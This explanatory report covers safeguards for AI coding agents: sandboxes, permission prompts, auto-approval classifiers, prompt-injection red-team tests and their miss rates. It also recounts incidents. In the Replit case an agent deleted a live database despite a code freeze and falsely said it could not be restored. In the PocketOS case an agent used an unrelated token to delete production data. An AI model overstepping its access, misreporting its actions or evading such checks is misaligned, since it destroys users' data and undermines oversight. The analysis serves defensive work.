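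Isolation can hinder monitoring. Security teams at companies evaluating Cowork found that the software they use to monitor employees' computers couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but it acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A team that chooses a virtual machine should plan to collect logs from inside it.

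Limits on time and money protect against both attackers and agents stuck in loops. Dehghantanha describes attacks that run up a victim's bills, and an agent that retries a failing test all night can do the same. One of Anthropic's example configurations gives the agent's container two gigabytes of memory, two processors and at most 100 running processes. The process limit stops a program from copying itself until the machine stalls. The team should also cap what each session can spend on model calls and enforce the cap outside the sandbox. If the agent can rent cloud servers, those servers need a separate cap because they may keep running after the agent stops.

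An emergency stop should end everything the agent has started, because closing the chat window may leave a program running in the background. Dehghantanha's version revokes the agent's credentials, cuts its network access at the proxy and shuts down the sandbox, none of which requires the agent's cooperation. Teams should test the stop before they need it, partly to learn how long it takes. An agent can upload a small file within a second, so a stop works better against a long series of bad actions than against a single leak.

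A first experiment on a disposable copy doesn't need a separate product for each of these controls. The untouched original serves as the snapshot, and a sandbox with no credentials and no network connection separates the agent from production.

### How strong the isolation needs to be

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The important part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and network connections. Programs access these through system calls to the kernel. If sandboxed code can make system calls directly to the host's kernel, a flaw in that kernel may let the code escape.

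| Type | What it shares with the host | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox, such as Bubblewrap or Seatbelt | The kernel and any files the rules expose | Very little slowdown and simple to set up |
| Container, such as Docker | The kernel, but with its own view of files, programs and network | Little slowdown, but protection depends on the settings |
| gVisor | The kernel, behind a substitute that handles most system calls | Almost none for pure calculation; about 2 times slower for simple system calls; up to 10–200 times slower for opening and closing many files |
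| MicroVM, such as Firecracker | The hardware and the software that runs virtual machines, but not the kernel | Can start in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory; harder to set up and run |

These figures come from Anthropic's deployment guide, which still rates the overhead of virtual machines as high in general. NVIDIA considers virtualization overhead often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. The slowdown probably depends on the work. Installing thousands of small files could be very slow under gVisor, while a long calculation would barely slow down.

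NVIDIA recommends full virtualization because coding agents run arbitrary code by design, so an attacker can target the kernel directly. Anthropic accepts a shared kernel for some uses but recommends stronger isolation when an agent handles untrusted content or serves several customers. It also cautions that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, since the software that runs them can have flaws.

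Anthropic has found standard isolation software dependable, and the part that failed was a proxy it had written itself. For a small team, this suggests using well-tested components and spending the remaining effort on what they expose to the agent. A strong container gives little protection if it includes the developer's home folder, and even less if it includes the Docker socket, which accepts commands for Docker and so effectively grants control of the host. A process sandbox is a reasonable start for a team working on its own code with no valuable secrets nearby. It is a weaker choice for a model that is good at finding software flaws, which could look for one in the kernel.

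### What the tools do by default

Many users will keep whatever settings a tool comes with. The defaults below come from the companies' documentation and may change with any update.

| Tool | Isolation by default | Network access by default |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's machine (June 2026) | Sandbox on, with writes limited to the workspace | Off |
| Codex in the cloud (June 2026) | Separate container | On during setup, off while the agent works |
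| Claude Code on the user's machine (October 2026) | Sandbox off | With the sandbox on, no domains allowed until someone approves them |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Separate virtual machine | Limited |
| Gemini CLI (August 2026) | Whole-program sandbox off until the user enables it | With the sandbox on, open under the standard macOS profile |

By default, Codex therefore runs commands in a sandbox with no network access. Claude Code by default relies on permission rules, prompts and a classifier, which act before a command runs but don't confine it once it starts. The difference is only in the settings, since Claude Code's sandbox is just as strict about new domains when it is turned on.

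The macOS profile described in Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* confines writes to the project folder but allows broad file reads and open network access. It therefore protects well against mistaken deletions but does little to prevent data theft. Google also offers stricter profiles, including some that send traffic through a proxy.

Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to consumer accounts on 18 June 2026 and directed those users to its Antigravity tools, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Customers with paid access keys can still use Gemini CLI. When Antigravity introduced a sandbox for terminal commands, the blogger DeepakNess quoted Google documentation that listed it as off by default. Google's service for companies is stricter. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a hosted sandbox with no external network access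 unless the customer lists the domains it needs.

Other tools let the user or administrator decide whether to use a sandbox. In the command-line version of Devin, another coding agent, the sandbox is optional unless a company requires it. A team should check the setting and then test it, for instance by asking the agent to create a file outside the project folder and confirming that the attempt fails.

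### What a sandbox can't contain

The main limit of a sandbox is that programs outside it may use files the agent wrote inside it without checking them. Zed is a code editor with a built-in agent, and its *Sandboxing* documentation gives the example of a Makefile, which contains instructions for building a program. An agent can add a malicious instruction to the Makefile without breaking the sandbox's rules. When the developer later builds the program in an ordinary terminal, the instruction runs with the developer's full access.

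Some editors run parts of a project's code to analyse it, without anyone typing a command. Matin raises the same concern about packages, because a malicious one that the agent adds in a restricted environment may later run on a company's servers.

An attacker can also supply the files. Anthropic received three reports between mid-2025 and January 2026 about code that ran before Claude Code's users had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, an attacker put a command in a project's settings file, and Claude Code ran it on startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user has answered.

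A team can reduce the danger by protecting configuration files, running builds and tests inside the sandbox too, and reading the agent's changes before any outside program uses them. But a coding agent's code is meant to run outside the sandbox eventually, so at some point the team has to decide whether to trust it.

### An agent that installs packages and opens a pull request

Suppose a team wants an agent to fix a bug in a private GitHub repository. The fix needs a new package, and the agent should finish with a pull request, which lets a person review the changes before merging them. This job requires far less access than the agent would have under the quickest arrangement, which is to run it under a developer's account with open internet access and that developer's GitHub token.

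The team starts with a fresh virtual machine that contains a copy of this one repository, but not the developer's home folder or any credentials. GitHub still holds the original, so the team can delete the machine afterwards, whatever state it is in.

Before the agent starts work, the harness installs the packages the project already uses. Packages can run their own scripts during installation, which is a good reason to keep secrets out of this stage too. The harness then closes the network connection, and the agent reads the code, edits it and runs the tests offline.

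When the agent asks for the new package, the harness checks the exact name and looks up known problems. Matin mentions a service from the security company Socket that scores packages for risk, though a good score doesn't prove that a package is safe. The download comes from a read-only mirror, a copy of the public package registry that accepts no uploads. Allowing the registry's own domain would be riskier because it also accepts uploads. A hijacked agent could publish the team's private code there under an attacker's account, much as Claude uploaded files to an attacker's account in the Cowork case. A proxy that sees only the destination of an encrypted connection couldn't distinguish that upload from a download.

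The agent delivers its work by sending its changes to a Git proxy, which accepts only uploads to one new branch of this repository. The proxy also rejects changes to the files that configure GitHub's automatic tests. GitHub runs those tests outside the agent's sandbox, so they should have no access to production secrets. The harness opens the pull request through a separate request to GitHub, using a title and description from the agent and a token that the agent never sees. The agent has no way to approve or merge the pull request.

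The team might also limit each session to one hour and $10, and keep a record on another machine of every tool call and connection. To stop the agent, the team shuts down the virtual machine and revokes the session's Git credential.

If an attacker took complete control of this agent, the likely loss would be $10, some wasted time and a bad branch that nobody has to merge. The agent could hide a little data in the names of the packages it requests, but only the operators of the mirror and perhaps the registry would see those names. If the model is hosted, the company that runs it also receives the code, which a sandbox can't prevent.

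The serious remaining danger is that a reviewer merges a harmful change because it looks correct. The reviewer should check new packages, build instructions and any file that another program runs automatically most carefully, since these can do damage even when the bug fix is sound.

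## Can human approval carry the early phase, and what can replace it?

In the pull-request example, a person reviews the agent's work once, at the end. Many coding agents also show permission prompts before individual commands. These prompts are the usual first safeguard because a team can add them with little code and before it has seen any failures. They only help if people read them, and several studies from 2026 suggest that people often don't.

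### What users do with permission prompts

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. A plan describes the work in ordinary language and comes up once per task, while a permission prompt shows a shell command and may appear many times a day. Users seem to read the plans, but they may reject one because they want a different feature, so the 39% rate doesn't measure whether they would notice a dangerous plan.

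Many users avoid the approval prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a script can do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

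OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file included standing approval for a command that starts another Codex session with its checks off.

Some of these shortcuts end in accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of them, actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

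Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still often approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as reading secrets, reaching the internet and running destructive commands. It found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who didn't (43%). The sample was not random and the answers were self-reported, so the exact percentages matter less than the lack of a link between reviewing code carefully and reviewing actions carefully.

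*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A team should therefore be wary of treating a long run of approvals as a sign that its agent is safe.

### The test with 1,053 paid testers

None of these figures measures how often people approve dangerous commands, since most prompts are for harmless ones. To measure that, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

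The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses an action classifier instead of prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it allowed. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly. Even the early rate is poor, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

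The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful than a developer who might lose a week's work, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison, and it published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused in the same study, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These limits don't easily explain such a large gap, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate for engineers working on their own systems.

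Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. A model graded sessions for harm that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. At the level of damage to a production system, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

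### Where a person's approval still helps

Showing people fewer prompts should help, but the early-session rate suggests it isn't enough. They also need to see what an action will do. In the survey of 203 developers, those who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines an agent changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. This is only a correlation, but a diff gives people something concrete to check. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts also show whether an action is recoverable. For example, a prompt might state that a command will delete 4,000 files and that this morning's snapshot contains all but 12 of them, which few people could work out from the command.

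Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and some of its customers do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks every tool call by hand when an agent touches production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. Both reserve human attention for a few actions that are hard to undo, which is a sensible way to use it. Anthropic chose these customers for its own website, so the examples don't show how common this practice is.

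Having a person approve plans instead of commands has a different weakness, because the agent may sway the person's judgment. In an Anthropic experiment described in Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional farm programme. For each of four choices of method, the researchers secretly instructed the agent to argue for one of two reasonable options, picked at random. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without any influence. When they had already preferred the other option, they switched 60% of the time. Following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were reasonable, but a reviewer who hears the agent's case for a plan may be less independent than the 39% rejection rate suggests.

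For an early agent, human approval can work as a check on rare and serious actions if a sandbox makes the rest safe enough to run without approval. It can't be the main safeguard for an agent that has a developer's full access and asks about every command.

### How auto mode decides

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to clean up old test results. Anthropic describes a sequence of checks in which most actions never reach the classifier.

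The agent first searches the project for result files. Claude Code allows this immediately because its search and read tools are on a fixed list of tools that can't change anything. Users can add their own rules for specific commands. In auto mode, Claude Code still applies narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, but sets aside broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

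Next, the agent edits a project file so that future results go to a different folder. The classifier doesn't check edits inside the project folder either.

The agent then issues a shell command to delete the old results. Shell commands go to the classifier, as do web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. A fast filter first decides only whether to block the command, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the command, the command runs. If the filter flags it, the same model reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step about what the command would do and whether the user authorized it. Here it should allow the deletion, because the user asked for it.

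Now suppose the agent also tries to empty a storage area shared by the whole team, because it contains old results too. The user never mentioned shared storage, and the deletion may be permanent, so the classifier should block it. Under the classifier's instructions, anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorized until the user approves it. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, stay blocked even if the user approves them in the conversation, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

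A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than get around the block. This makes false alarms tolerable, since most require only one extra attempt. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking a person, or ends the session if nobody is there to ask. The limit matters because each attempt is another chance for the classifier to miss a dangerous action. If it missed 17% of dangerous attempts and the attempts were independent, an agent with three tries would get at least one through 43% of the time.

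When a command runs, the injection probe checks its output before the agent reads it. The classifier never reads that output. An attacker therefore has to get past the probe and then persuade the agent to issue a command that still looks like something the user wanted.

A team that builds a similar system also has to decide what happens when the classifier returns no verdict. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code denies an action if it requests a verdict from the server and receives none. A slow or broken connection then interrupts the work but doesn't leave the agent unchecked.

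### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's comments. An agent about to delete something might write that the user had implicitly approved it earlier, and a classifier that read this could accept the claim. People can be persuaded in the same way, as the analysts in the farm experiment were. Without the comments, the classifier has to judge the action against what the user actually wrote.

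Anthropic also removes tool outputs, because prompt injections arrive through them. If a web page contains an instruction to upload a password file, the classifier only has to check whether the user asked for the upload, and it doesn't need the page for that.

Anthropic also tested giving the classifier other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made it worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because its input didn't include those requests.

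The chosen design leaves the classifier without some facts it needs. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never typed that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Claude Code now supplies some of these facts directly. For example, before a Git command that could discard unsaved work, it gives the classifier the current state of the project. Because these facts come from the harness, the agent can't slant them as easily as it could slant its own account of them.

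### What the error rates mean over 10,000 actions

The 0.4% false-positive rate and 17% false-negative rate that Anthropic published in March 2026 are for both stages together. The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of the real overeager actions. The reasoning stage therefore removes most false alarms but also allows some overeager actions that the filter had correctly flagged.

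Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and these rates apply.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 9,990) | Dangerous actions missed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 10 |
| Fast filter alone | about 849 | about 0.7 |
| Fast filter and reasoning stage | about 40 | about 1.7 |

The reasoning stage prevents about 800 false alarms but lets through one more dangerous action. The agent could hardly work without this stage. With the fast filter alone, a session would reach the limit of 20 denials after about 235 harmless actions, and a person would have to take over. With both stages, it would reach the limit after about 5,000.

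Even so, only about eight of the 48 blocked actions would be dangerous. Dangerous actions are so rare that a small error rate on harmless ones produces most of the alarms. Users who see mostly false alarms may learn to override them, which would bring back approval fatigue.

A 17% miss rate, or about two dangerous actions out of ten, is much better than missing all of them, but it is still too high if one of those actions could destroy the company's only copy of its customer data. If the misses are independent, the chance of stopping all ten is about 16%. The 17% comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

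Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (the pull request) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits. It describes auto mode as a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, and arguably a step back for those who carefully review every action.

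### Later tests, and why their results differ

Anthropic then asked Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the classifier. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested the classifier, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Among these unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of the ones it had previously missed and missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

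Neither company says in its account of the pilot who paid for it. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the pilot as the first in a planned series for AI developers, and Apollo sells monitoring software, so it has a commercial interest in such work. Testing with attacks Anthropic hadn't seen is still a strength, because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to them.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had earlier tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and got far worse results. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorized actions that followed. One reason was that edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, and these made up 37% of all actions that changed something. When the expected command was unavailable,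 agents edited the project's state files instead, with much the same effect. The classifier also missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did examine and wrongly blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Source | Miss rate | Missed out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to send data out | Anthropic, March | 5.7% | 0.6 |
| Attacks inserted into coding sessions | Anthropic, with Apollo | 7% | 0.7 |
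| Commands shown to paid testers | Anthropic, August | 11% | 1.1 |
| Real overeager actions | Anthropic, March | 17% | 1.7 |
| Unauthorized actions on ambiguous requests | Ji and colleagues | 81% | 8.1 |

These results can't be ranked, and the drop from 17% in March to 7% in the summer doesn't show that auto mode improved, because a miss rate depends on the test cases as well as the classifier. A command that uploads a password file is dangerous whatever the user asked for, while deleting a branch is dangerous only if the user meant something else. The same classifier will therefore have a lower miss rate on a test made mostly of uploads than on one made of ambiguous deletions. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to a different workload and don't treat the two as contradictory. The classifier also changed between tests. In March it ran on Sonnet 4.6,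 and its current default is Sonnet 5.

Approval methods can be compared fairly only on the same cases. The tester study compared people with the classifier this way, and Apollo compared the classifier before and after the changes. A new team needs cases that resemble its own agent's work. If its users write vague requests about shared servers, the 81% may be a better guide to its risk than the 7%.

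### Checking what a command does

Some dangerous commands look harmless however carefully anyone reads them. For example, `make clean` conventionally deletes the files a build has produced, but what it deletes depends on the project's Makefile and may include the source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each shell command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper takes a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the command with the network off, and gives a separate model a short report of the files it changed and the connections it tried to make. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

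The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which a requested tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Inside Claude Code, 63% of the tasks ended in harm with auto mode's own classifier, and 7% did with Caper in its place. Caper blocked only 2% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. A model that only predicted the effects from the files involved prevented slightly more harm than the standalone version of Caper, but it blocked 62% of the harmless tasks.

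The designers tested their own system, and they ran Anthropic's auto mode with other companies' models, so the 63% doesn't measure the product Anthropic's customers use. An attacker could also write a tool that behaves well until it detects that it has left the sandbox, and Caper can't undo anything outside the sandbox, such as a message already sent. Still, the method suits an early agent, because the sandbox and snapshots it depends on should already be there.

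### The commissioned injection test

Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test how well agents resist prompt injection. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, with hidden instructions meant to make an agent leak data, commit fraud or steal passwords. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.8% succeeded with Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode, and 19% succeeded with full access.

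The zero is weak evidence about the classifier, because the newest Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. Only 0.09% succeeded with all of auto mode's protection switched off. The Codex figures are better evidence that a reviewing model helps, since the success rate fell by more than two-thirds. But they come from one version of Codex, and OpenAI released an update to Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards that both companies build into theirs.

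Ten runs of one scenario also don't count as ten independent attacks. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successful attacks would still be compatible with about 4% of attacks working. Real attackers keep trying until something succeeds, so their attacks aren't a random sample. Later in August, Willison (2026) relayed a researcher's claim to have found an attack on auto mode that works 80% of the time.

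### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Auto-review builds on Codex's default sandbox, where commands that stay within the sandbox's limits run without review. When the agent needs to exceed those limits, for instance to download something, it has to request approval. Auto-review sends that request to a second Codex agent instead of a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes only who reviews the request and doesn't loosen the sandbox.

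| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and edits outside the project | Requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mainly to cross the sandbox boundary |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Also the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning |
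| When it stops the agent | After 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn |

OpenAI's reviewer can therefore check where "job abc123" came from, which Anthropic's can't. But it also receives the agent's comments and any hostile text in a web page, and either could mislead it. OpenAI acknowledges that its testers found ways to trick Auto-review into approving commands. No published test compares the two designs with the same models and cases, so it isn't clear which is better.

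Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how much human review Auto-review saves with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Auto-review therefore left people with three questions to answer, instead of 720 requests that would have taken six hours to review at 30 seconds each.

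Comparing the seven denials favorably with the 40 false alarms in the earlier example would be misleading, because auto-review never examined the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, where an agent can still delete the user's uncommitted work. Anthropic's classifier examines shell commands even when a sandbox confines them.

OpenAI's measure of false alarms assumes that its users were right to approve requests. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that those users had approved. If they clicked through prompts as readily as Claude Code's users do, some of the requests were probably dangerous, and Auto-review may have been right to deny some of the remaining 0.9%.

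OpenAI tested Auto-review on artificial cases of dangerous actions because real ones are rare in its own traffic. Auto-review caught 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The catch rate for injections fell to 90.2% when OpenAI added ones meant to delete or tamper with data, though OpenAI considered most of the extra misses not serious enough to block. OpenAI warns that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, which could make a harmful request look routine or do its damage inside the sandbox.

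### What a team can build before it has users

Much of auto mode needed no record of past use. A team can write a list of read-only tools on the first day, allow edits that version control can undo, and forbid a few actions outright. It can also limit the number of denials, refuse any action that gets no verdict, and hide the agent's explanations from the classifier. The team can run artificial tests early too, such as the 1,000 attempts to send data out that Anthropic generated.

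Other parts depended on people using the agent. Anthropic took its examples of overeager behaviour from a log of real incidents, and looked at the permission rules people had written to choose which broad ones to set aside. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls. The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic used them to decide how cautious the fast filter should be and what the classifier should read. Before anyone had used Claude Code, Anthropic could have built a classifier but couldn't have measured its errors on real work.

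Manual approval in the early phase thus also produces examples that a team can later use to test a classifier. A refusal, especially with a short reason, shows something the agent should not have tried. Approvals are much less informative because many come from people who didn't read the prompt. The team should also record harmful actions that people approved and regretted, or its examples will include only the dangers that users already notice.

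A small team will collect such examples slowly. Anthropic had only 52, even though its employees use Claude Code. If a new team gathered five and its classifier caught all five, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. The team would do better to start with an existing classifier, such as the one in Claude Code or the open-source Auto-review, and add its own rules about which servers and data are off limits. It can then use its few real examples to look for obvious gaps, while the sandbox and backups limit the damage from mistakes the team hasn't found.

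## What has happened when agents got powers before safeguards?

In July 2025, and again in April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. Both accidents are unusually well documented because the user and the vendor each described them publicly. They happened in everyday use, unlike the 2026 incidents in which agents under test at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute attacked outside systems. In both deletions, the agent had access it didn't need, and fairly ordinary controls would have stopped it.

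### Replit's shared database

Replit is a website where people build apps by telling an agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent more than 100 hours over nine days using it to build an app for SaaStr, his business community. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

The agent could do this because the live app and the version under construction shared one database. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the team had never considered this possibility. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but these warnings were only text in a prompt. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent kept a working connection to the live data.

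The agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore the database, but SaaStr recovered the data. SaaStr describes the agent's false statement as deception. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. No published source settles which explanation is right. In either case, a user who relied on the agent's answer might have given up on data that still existed, so a team should know how to restore its backups without asking the agent.

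Masad promised separate development and production databases on 20 July, and Replit was beta testing them within the month, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. By 1 August 2025, the agent could also read the company's documentation, according to Replit's changelog. Replit's *Development and production* explains that the agent now can't modify the production database. The agent reads live data through a read-only copy. When a user publishes a new version, Replit flags database changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. If someone deletes a production database by mistake, Replit can recover it for seven days afterward.

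Separating the databases from the start would have prevented this accident, even without a classifier or injection probe. The retrofit took much longer than the first announcement suggests. Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so two apps and their published versions could all use the same data. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the accident.

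### PocketOS and the missing undo

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the system. The agent found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

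To do that, it needed a token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent deleted the production volume, along with the backups stored on it, with a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. Crane says this took nine seconds.

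Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own rules both prohibited the agent from taking destructive steps unless the user asked for them, but these written rules didn't prevent the deletion. When Crane questioned it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model composes such an explanation after the event, so it's weak evidence of what caused the deletion, though many reports call it a confession.

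Railway lacked the control that mattered most, a grace period for volumes deleted through its API. Those deletions took effect immediately, while customers who deleted a volume on the website had 48 hours to undo it. When a customer, sungkhum, asked about this in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, Railway replied that the website had offered the grace period for some time. So the company had already built the safeguard but hadn't applied it to the API, which agents use.

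The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the rental companies reconstruct the missing data from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Abdelwahab. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported the recovery. The lasting harm was therefore much smaller than Crane's first post suggested.

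Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, but that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. Railway's narrower tokens cover a single workspace, project or environment, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention one that covers only domains. A token limited to the production project might still have been able to delete that project's volume.

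After the accident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delayed the deletion of backups. Crane had asked for something stricter, a confirmation step that an agent couldn't complete by itself. That would have broken many automated scripts, which depend on the API carrying out requests without confirmation. A delay leaves those scripts working, but it helps only if somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours.

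PocketOS couldn't have added a delay to Railway's API, but it could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, blocked the agent's connection to Railway, or stored recent backups with another company. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security called this an access control failure, not a hallucination. Keeper sells access controls, so he has a commercial interest in that diagnosis, but the sequence of events supports it. An action classifier might also have blocked the call, since nobody had asked for a deletion, but keeping the token from the agent would have been more dependable.

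A team can check whether its provider has a similar gap by creating a volume with nothing important on it, deleting it through the API with the kind of token an agent might find, and then trying to recover it.

### A protocol released before its authorization rules

Railway now steers agents towards a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Users sign in through a browser and choose which projects the agent may manage, so no long-lived token is stored in a file. When Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, the core specification did not yet include authentication (checking who is calling) or authorization (deciding what the caller may do), although developers could create their own methods, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024).

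There was a reason to delay access checks. According to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, early users downloaded MCP servers and ran them locally. A server that only its owner's computer can reach has less need to check who is calling. But the first version of MCP could already send messages over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. Developers could therefore also put servers on the internet, but they had to design the access checks themselves.

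The official changelogs, beginning with the one that the Model Context Protocol (2025) published in March, record how the rules developed.

| Revision | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No common rules |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1, which lets users grant an application limited access without giving it their password |
| June 2025 | The client must state which server a token is for |
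| November 2025 | The client can request further permissions when a task needs them |

The June change addressed an attack in which a malicious server obtains a token meant for another service and uses it there. According to the Model Context Protocol's June 2025 changelog, naming the intended server prevents this. Under a change listed in the protocol's November 2025 changelog, an agent can ask for more access later, so it has less reason to start with too much.

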